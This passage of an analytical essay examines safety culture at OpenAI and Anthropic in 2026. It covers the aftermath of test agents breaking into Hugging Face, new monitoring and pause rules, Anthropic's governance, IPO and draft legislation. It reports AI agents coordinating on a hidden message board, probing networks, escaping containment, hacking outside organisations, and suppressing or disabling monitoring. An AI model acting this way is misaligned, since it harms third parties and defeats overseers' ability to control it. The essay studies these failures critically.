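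OpenAI gave no reason for the advice of 27 June. Agents on a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, so the alert may have seemed to show that the test was working as intended. Similarly, NASA's engineers had a plausible explanation each time they found a burnt O-ring.

Information also failed to reach leaders. One team knew about the message board in May, and responders knew about it in June. But OpenAI concedes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents were unaware of it and did not understand why the agents' cooperation mattered. This closely resembles what Vaughan called structural secrecy at NASA.

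It is hard to tell who was responsible for containing the agents, because OpenAI mentions on-call staff, responders and leaders but doesn't identify one person or team in charge. Afterwards it promised to specify which teams must take part when a model misbehaves, and who decides whether to pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. A clear rule about who approves a restart would have mattered a great deal on 7 July.

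Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about agents attacking its own systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI told the public that its models were behind the attack on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

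OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so better monitoring will help only if the people who receive the alerts are willing to act on them.

### What OpenAI let outsiders examine

OpenAI voluntarily asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Two METR employees and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to clear up questions and give them more complete data. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They accepted no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

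OpenAI also confined the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and excluded its own inquiry, its planned fixes and the earlier incidents in training. It could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from the general terms of the arrangement. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the text acknowledges. The investigators also admitted that they had made some decisions about wording and redaction partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

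METR did not examine why OpenAI staff let the June test continue or restarted testing in July. The public therefore has independent evidence about the agents, but nearly everything it knows about those decisions comes from OpenAI. METR has since called for deeper inquiries into such incidents, in which investigators could interview staff and run the models themselves, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and wanted that access required by law after serious incidents.

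In August, a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop this kind of testing until it could show that the tests were safe, and to protect employees who reported harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Pauses and new rules

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model mainly responsible for the incident. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training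 run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many other tasks involving OpenAI's new model, Astra, would stay paused until staff moved them to more secure environments.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a total. The clearest figure is for monitoring, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the extra computing.

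OpenAI's new incident plan includes a less visible change that may matter more than the pauses. Staff who receive a severe alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In June the test kept running because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Now staff who want to continue have to justify it, as in the Navy's SUBSAFE programme.

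On 20 September the new controls failed on a smaller scale when a model in training used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's later account, so training had resumed by mid-October.

In late September OpenAI also proposed industry-wide rules, which it said it was already putting into practice. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, a team would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that a training run is safe, before starting it. Several senior managers would review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert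 in time, the run would pause automatically. Unlike the technical fixes of August, these rules are meant to give managers more incentive to be careful.

At about the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The delay was fairly short. Exame reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November, and began offering a version of Sol in ChatGPT six days later. Outsiders cannot tell from the higher version number how much of the intervening time OpenAI spent fixing the original problem.

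In an overview of its safeguards on 18 November, OpenAI said that its most advanced models now train without live internet access and that a central "control room" can halt a research task's output within 35 seconds of an order. Because the control is central, it doesn't depend on each research team remembering to build its own off switch. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools.

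The rules are looser once employees start using a model in their own work. Employees can then give it access to more of the internet, the company's internal messages and its code, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring. But in early October OpenAI had reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and even disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

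### Altman's essay on limiting superintelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

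OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, researchers take the probability *p* that the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next, average −ln *p* over the text, and raise *e* to that average. A lower score is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI has promised to publish its scores over time, although they would be useful to competitors.

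Perplexity has drawbacks as a basis for an agreement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who suggested the measure on 22 November, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores because they come from its internal code. Altman and Brockman also didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to those that didn't. They did suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor the models, which Korbak says he had been warning his managers about.

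They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Nobody can test yet whether OpenAI would give up something so valuable. In the same essay, they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, joked about wishing someone could do something about the pace. The joke is a little unfair, because one company can't stop its rivals by stopping itself, and OpenAI says it doesn't know whether they follow comparable standards. But OpenAI paused on its own in September, so it can hold back without waiting for an agreement.

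### Robinson's objection to trial and error

In his October essay in The Atlantic, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, said he expects trial and error to lead to periodic failures. He blamed these on OpenAI's culture more than on any single rule, so he would not expect better rules to be enough. He had met no colleagues at OpenAI who came from aviation or reactor safety.

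That last point is only one man's experience at a company with several thousand employees, and OpenAI employs computer security specialists. But it would help explain some of the mistakes in July. Someone who had worked at a reactor would probably have asked who had the authority to restart the tests, and on what evidence.

The sequence of events also supports Robinson's wider argument. OpenAI closed one escape route on 5 July, and the agents found another within three days. It rebuilt its research systems after July, and a model got out again in September. Each repair addressed the previous failure, as NASA's engineers did when they replaced the putty around the O-rings.

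California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a similar conclusion when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. He blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has tested his allegations. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

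OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. It responded to Robinson's criticism by saying that it keeps improving its safety measures. If other developers have the same problem, the incident is weaker evidence that OpenAI's culture is unusually bad, though this wouldn't show that the culture is good. Robinson's criticism might apply to the whole industry.

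### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI defended learning by experience before the incident. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that as AI became better at producing text and images, Altman and his colleagues decided that releasing it widely would expose its flaws quickly. When Jan Leike resigned in 2024, Altman and Brockman replied that there was "no proven playbook" for the path to AGI and that empirical understanding could help, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

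The best argument is that no set of tests can anticipate everything a new model will do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to it, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. A developer that waited for perfect tests before using the model might never have learned which tests it needed.

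Altman and Pachocki have also argued that wide release lets the rest of society prepare. They compared this to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. The comparison works well for faults such as GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025, which users noticed at once and OpenAI could reverse within days. It also suits AI because nobody can yet calculate its hazards the way engineers can calculate a nuclear reactor's.

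The argument is much weaker when one failure could do irreversible damage. Car crashes are local, and engineers and lawmakers had time to learn from thousands of them. Agents that can break into other companies could do far more harm in a single failure, to people who never agreed to the risk. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident, so society had no chance to prepare for the model, and a rule about releasing products in stages would not have prevented the incident.

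Robinson is therefore most persuasive about what OpenAI does inside its laboratories, where the most capable models run first, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. OpenAI's argument works best for limited releases with close monitoring and a working off switch. Aviation also learned a great deal from failure, but in that industry independent investigators publish the causes of a crash, and regulators can ground an aircraft until its maker has fixed it.

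### Whether OpenAI can stop before anyone is hurt

OpenAI's pauses could mean that its culture is able to stop itself, or that it acts only after something has gone wrong in public.

OpenAI now reacts to smaller signs of trouble, which is the better evidence for the favourable reading. In June, staff let a test continue after learning that its agents were using an improvised message board and probing the internal network. In September, the company stopped training all its most capable models after one got limited internet access. It also paused the long-task model over failures it found during internal use. It accepted these setbacks while The Next Web was reporting that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

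However, both training pauses came after a breach and under close public scrutiny. 凤凰网 linked the September pause to a growing number of reports of agents getting into sensitive areas, so the incident of 20 September may not have been the only reason. The two pauses lasted a total of only 25 days, while NASA grounded the shuttle for about a year after it lost foam again in 2005. AI development moves much faster than spaceflight, but OpenAI had to rebuild much of its research security in those 25 days. Altman said in mid-September that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). By then he had strong commercial and political reasons to say so.

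The less favourable reading better fits the period before 16 July, when OpenAI resumed testing despite warnings that nobody outside the company knew about. Since then, it has had almost no opportunity to be careful without outsiders watching. The new rules suggest that OpenAI has learned from the incident, but they do not yet show that it would give up a valuable launch over a warning that only its own staff had seen.

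A log of severe alerts would help settle the question. If OpenAI had often paused work over alerts that outsiders never heard about, its claim that it can stop itself would be much stronger. It would also help to know whether a senior manager has ever vetoed a training run, and what happened to their standing afterwards.

California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The number could reflect a poor safety culture, but it could also reflect a thorough search for failures. Better evidence would be how many of these incidents OpenAI's own staff caught early and whether they then stopped the work.

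OpenAI's internal messages from 27 June and from 5 to 7 July would be the most revealing evidence, because they could show whether anyone objected to continuing the tests and whether a deadline influenced the decision. If the lawsuit goes ahead, a judge could order the company to hand them over. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

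## Anthropic's pledges, trust and stock market listing

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, now its chief executive and president. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted to control a technology as powerful as AI. Some added that personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman played a part.

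The founders bet that people selected for their concern about safety would make better decisions under pressure. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to rank AI among the most neglected risks. The founders also expected that if a careful company succeeded commercially, its rivals would have to copy its standards. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top".

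But to set an example, Anthropic had to build frontier models, which gave OpenAI and Google another competitor. So the bet succeeds only if Anthropic's example encourages caution in its rivals more than the added competition pushes them to hurry.

### A promise to pause, and its replacement

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and listed the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic became able to build models faster than it could comply with those safeguards, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The policy allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but not in response to ordinary commercial competition.

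Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause development unless it has a "significant lead" over its competitors. Dario Amodei says that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so this condition may rarely be met. In place of the old rule, the company promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

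Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors continued. If the most careful developer stops, the least careful one sets the pace, and the careful one loses access to the latest models for research and much of its influence over policy. Anthropic also said that the science of testing was too immature to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Both arguments have some force. If one company out of five paused, the world would gain little time, and possibly none.

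Critics answer that a pledge was never a constraint if the company drops it when it becomes hard to keep. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic was already racing OpenAI, and people make binding promises because they expect to be tempted later. But the old policy affected some decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the next level. The company seems to have kept the policy while compliance was manageable and changed it before it could force a long halt.

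Chris Painter of METR raised a different worry with Time, that without fixed thresholds, danger might build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. NASA let its standard for the O-rings drift even though it had clear design rules, so drift would be even harder to notice at a developer with vaguer rules.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic's leaders could rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was their own policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to be harder for them to control. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees who have experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company.

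Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and now elect their own successors, without a shareholder vote. Their recent choices include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. Anthropic quoted the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, praising Cuéllar's background in law, governance and international affairs.

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove some of the company's directors, which they can do because they hold a special class of stock, Class T. Under the original design, they would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees also advise the board and management. They can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, according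 to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They would have to persuade their elected directors to do so, or replace them with directors who would.

From the start, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement, though Anthropic did not say how large a majority was needed. For its stock market listing in November 2026, the company had to disclose its whole voting structure in a prospectus, which lists five classes of stock.

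| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9 per cent on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | A single share with 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board, with generally no other vote | No |
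| E | Employees other than the founders | Special matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |

Each founder who stays at the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share. The founders also own almost equal numbers of ordinary shares, between about 241 million and 245 million each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Dario Amodei therefore can't control the company alone, though his colleagues may usually follow him.

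However, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes are therefore those who have pledged the most shares, which should make them less greedy than the average shareholder. They still have a reason to care about the share price, since their chosen charities gain when it rises.

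At OpenAI in 2023, staff reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic has in effect given its founders and staff a formal way to do something similar. This is more orderly, and overseers opposed by nearly everyone in a company will probably lose under any charter. But it leaves the trust weakest in the case that matters most, when founders and employees agree that a project is safe enough and the trustees do not.

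On thezvi's reading, the founders will largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and the trust will run it after that. The Class F share also expires eventually. This is a sensible plan for succession, because power would pass to an existing body rather than to whichever executive was best placed to take it. While the founders remain, the structure relies on their judgment, much as the nuclear navy relied on Rickover's.

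The newsletter also argues that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its early choices of director fit that description, as they included Jay Kreps, who runs a data software company, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Experienced business people may be better than OpenAI's old directors at questioning a chief executive, but they are less likely to notice when a safety test doesn't show what staff claim. The trustees have never publicly opposed management, so nobody outside the company knows how they would behave in a conflict. Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy required the board to consult them about changes, but whatever advice they gave did not prevent version 3.0.

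### What investors bought

Anthropic began trading on 19 November and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, but had fallen closer to $1 trillion when Nolan wrote nine days later.

Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders, so they can't replace the board for being too cautious. But Anthropic's computing contracts still put it under commercial pressure. It has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, or roughly $45 billion to $65 billion a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, and it can't cancel most of those contracts. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate,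 and it needs to keep selling at about that pace just to pay for the computing it has already ordered. It also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the listing, so it can easily afford a delay of weeks or months, but a halt of several years would be much harder to survive.

The prospectus warns investors that Anthropic's public mission could lead it to delay or give up opportunities, even if this hurts shareholders in the near term. It also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These warnings have some practical value because shareholders who later complain about a costly delay will have trouble claiming surprise. But thezvi found the discussion of existential risk very brief and thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

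The newsletter also reports that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. In September, Amodei had written that this "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", a passage Wiblin quotes. A company could believe that something is both dangerous and commercially necessary. If Anthropic does, production pressure is part of its business plan, and it will need unusual discipline to decide against pursuing recursive self-improvement.

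### Growth and two resignations

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Fortune that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five anonymous sources are weak evidence about a company that size, but Schein's theory predicts what they describe. Most of the staff must have joined recently, and a company that needs thousands of people can't select them for concern about AI risk as strictly as it selected the first few dozen.

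Anthropic's leadership has been far more stable. All seven founders still belong to the company that holds the Class F share, which should help Anthropic's culture survive rapid hiring. But it also means that Anthropic has not yet been through turnover like that at OpenAI, which lost most of its prominent safety leaders within its first decade. Nobody can tell how Anthropic would change if its founders began to leave.

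Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company of acting recklessly by continuing to develop advanced AI. On the day of the listing, he spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. He objects mainly to Anthropic's founding bet, so no improvement in its procedures would fully answer his objection. Several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported him, which is useful evidence about its culture because it shows that employees felt able to agree with a harsh critic while keeping their jobs.

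Shaya Zarkesh, another former researcher, was gentler in an open letter to his old colleagues. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), he credited Anthropic with attracting altruistic people and praised Amodei's concern as a leader. But his confidence that the company would make the world better had weakened before he left, and conversations with people elsewhere in the industry weakened it further. He concluded that he had been "far too cynical" about Altman. A company founded out of distrust of OpenAI's leaders could easily pass that distrust on to its recruits, and Zarkesh's change of mind suggests that Anthropic had passed it on to him.

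A few outsiders have become much more hostile to Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that many researchers he knows consider it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Nobody can check this opinion about the future, and Adler now co-runs an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for companies like Anthropic. Anthropic's spokesperson replied to Fortune's account in general terms, saying the company had tried to show that careful development can succeed commercially, and adding, "we remain true to our vision".

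### Refusing the Pentagon

The clearest case of Anthropic accepting a sacrifice concerns military use of its models rather than how fast it builds AI. It held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. Its terms prohibited the use of Claude, its family of AI models, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, arguing that a private supplier shouldn't dictate how the military operates. Anthropic refused, whereas Google gave the Pentagon a different answer.

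On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply chain risk. The label required every military contractor to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. Officials had previously reserved it for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth issued a formal decision under a second law, and the Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

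Anthropic sued over both designations and has won one case and lost the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin found on 27 August that the government had punished the company for criticising the government, and she permanently blocked the first designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

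On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. The law in that case covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, even without a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national security work, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions officials disliked.

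Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company could keep its safety promises if a safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a ban (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided two days later, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to a rehearing. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

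Anthropic's leaders should get credit for the risk they took by refusing, even though the refusal ended up costing the company little. In February they were risking their business with every company that sells to the American military, and they could not have known how it would turn out. The appeals court noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had risen above $900 billion since the ban.

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy had taken effect three days before the ban. In the same week that Anthropic kept a promise that could lose it customers, it gave up another that could have put it behind its competitors. Limits on surveillance and weapons were also likely to be popular with its staff and many of its other customers, whereas a long pause would have been unpopular with investors and would have let competitors overtake it. The Pentagon dispute is therefore not good evidence of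 how Anthropic would behave if safety required it to stop.

### The July break-ins

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it declined to name. Its staff had found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported similar intrusions during tests of their models in 2026.

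This counts against the idea that careful people make a careful company. Anthropic had selected its staff for concern about safety since its founding, and it still made roughly the same mistake as its competitors. The company acted responsibly by conducting a large review of past failures and publishing the findings, but better monitoring would have caught the models' behavior as it happened. Vaughan's account of NASA makes the mistake less surprising, because conscientious people can miss a danger when the system around them treats it as part of a normal test.

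### A bill that would limit who can stop training

In October 2026 Politico revealed that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress a draft law on frontier AI. The draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and submit to regular checks by independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay. Evaluators who found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the draft would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

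The dispute is mainly about what could happen next. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model under the bill only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could order a halt. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the bill would override state rules on publishing risks, outside audits and reporting serious incidents.

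Wiblin objected that this brake would be very hard to use. The government would have to explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and show that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would give no weight to the regulator's judgment. An order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. He doubted whether even a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent. The leaked text also listed the power to halt a dangerous model among those states might lose, but a drafting gap left that clause without effect.

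Anthropic defends the bill by saying it would give the government a new power to block dangerous models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had offered. He also thought it was weaker in some important ways than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before the House of Representatives. In comments reprinted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock said one good reason to limit emergency powers is that a president who disliked a particular company could abuse them. Anthropic had recently experienced this. Besides the Pentagon ban, the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

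That fear explains why Anthropic would want a judge to approve a halt, but not why states should lose powers as well, since California's officials are not part of the administration Anthropic has been fighting. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general ask the same court for an order, which would protect the company from a hostile president without leaving one cabinet member as the only person able to start the process. thezvi was harsher and argued that the policy team had given Anthropic's business interests and political risks more weight than safety.

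Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The draft is consistent with this only if a law with such a weak power to halt models counts as strong. After the leak, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and blamed poor communication. Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches. When Wiblin wrote, it had not offered to let the states themselves stop training.

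The episode is more damaging than an ordinary policy disagreement because Anthropic worked on the draft out of public view. Employees who might have objected had no chance to until a news outlet published the story.

### The training delay of November 2026

In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to CNA, he warned that AI agents working together might take over the whole internet within a year, possibly within six months. He wanted developers to slow down together. Anthropic offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what its rivals did. According to thezvi, the prospectus makes clear that the rest of the plan depends on the whole industry.

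In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down alone by delaying the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

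Some of the other measures may matter as much as the delay. Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its new standards, and limited its staff's use of one model while testing continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop more powerful ones. That rule would apply while outsiders can't see a model at all, which is when OpenAI's worst failures happened.

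Anthropic's delay is fairly close to a costly precaution taken before any public incident. OpenAI's two training pauses came soon after its agents had escaped, whereas Anthropic's delay came four months after it disclosed its break-ins and was longer than both pauses combined. Amodei also promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied in January.

It is uncertain, however, how much the six-week delay will hurt Anthropic. EconoTimes reported that the investment firm Wedbush did not expect the essay to change Anthropic's revenue or computing costs much in the near term. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks earlier. It also published the news 11 days after its shares began trading, too late to affect the price at which it sold them. Six weeks matters when rivals are only a few months behind, but the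 delay will seem more harmful if one of them takes the lead because of it.

In his second essay, Amodei rejects a general pause as impossible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In 2023 Anthropic's written policy named the conditions under which the company would stop. The promise now depends on whether Amodei and his colleagues believe AI can be built safely, and they will have to judge this when stopping could lose them a great deal of money and influence.

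He also called for regulators who could block the training and internal use of models when the risks are unacceptable, a much lower threshold than the imminent catastrophe that the draft bill requires. If Anthropic now lobbies for this lower threshold, its critics will have won an important change, but the essay will matter little if the company returns to Congress with the October text.

### What rivals copied

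Safety frameworks are Anthropic's best evidence for a race to the top. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and Meta and xAI published theirs in 2025. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because METR had been promoting the idea and governments got 16 companies to promise such frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul. But Anthropic went first and gave the others a document to imitate.

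Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". They gave Anthropic a C+, the highest grade of the nine companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI failed.

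If the race to the top worked well, the leading companies would have similarly good grades. The small gap could mean that OpenAI and Google caught up or that Anthropic fell to their level. The second seems more accurate on the question of pausing. The institute has long called for strong action against catastrophic risk and chose reviewers who share its concerns, so its grades are probably strict. That would lower scores overall more than it would change the gaps between companies.

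The offer of embedded evaluators drew a quicker response. Within days, Altman promised to match it, though OpenAI has so far delivered only part of what he promised. OpenAI set the example on training pauses by stopping first, though only after its accidents. Rivals have not adopted anything like the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Zarkesh argued in his letter that a company that has "alienated" its rivals will find it hard to lead them by example, even with better standards, according to EconoTimes. He criticised Amodei for what he saw as a dismissive reference to a major safety disclosure by OpenAI, and wanted rival developers to build trust and agree on shared standards. He also warned that an adversarial Anthropic could make safety worse across the industry in some circumstances. Anthropic has justified at least one unfriendly policy, its restriction on using Claude Fable 5 to develop frontier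 AI, by saying it fears helping other companies build powerful systems without comparable safeguards.

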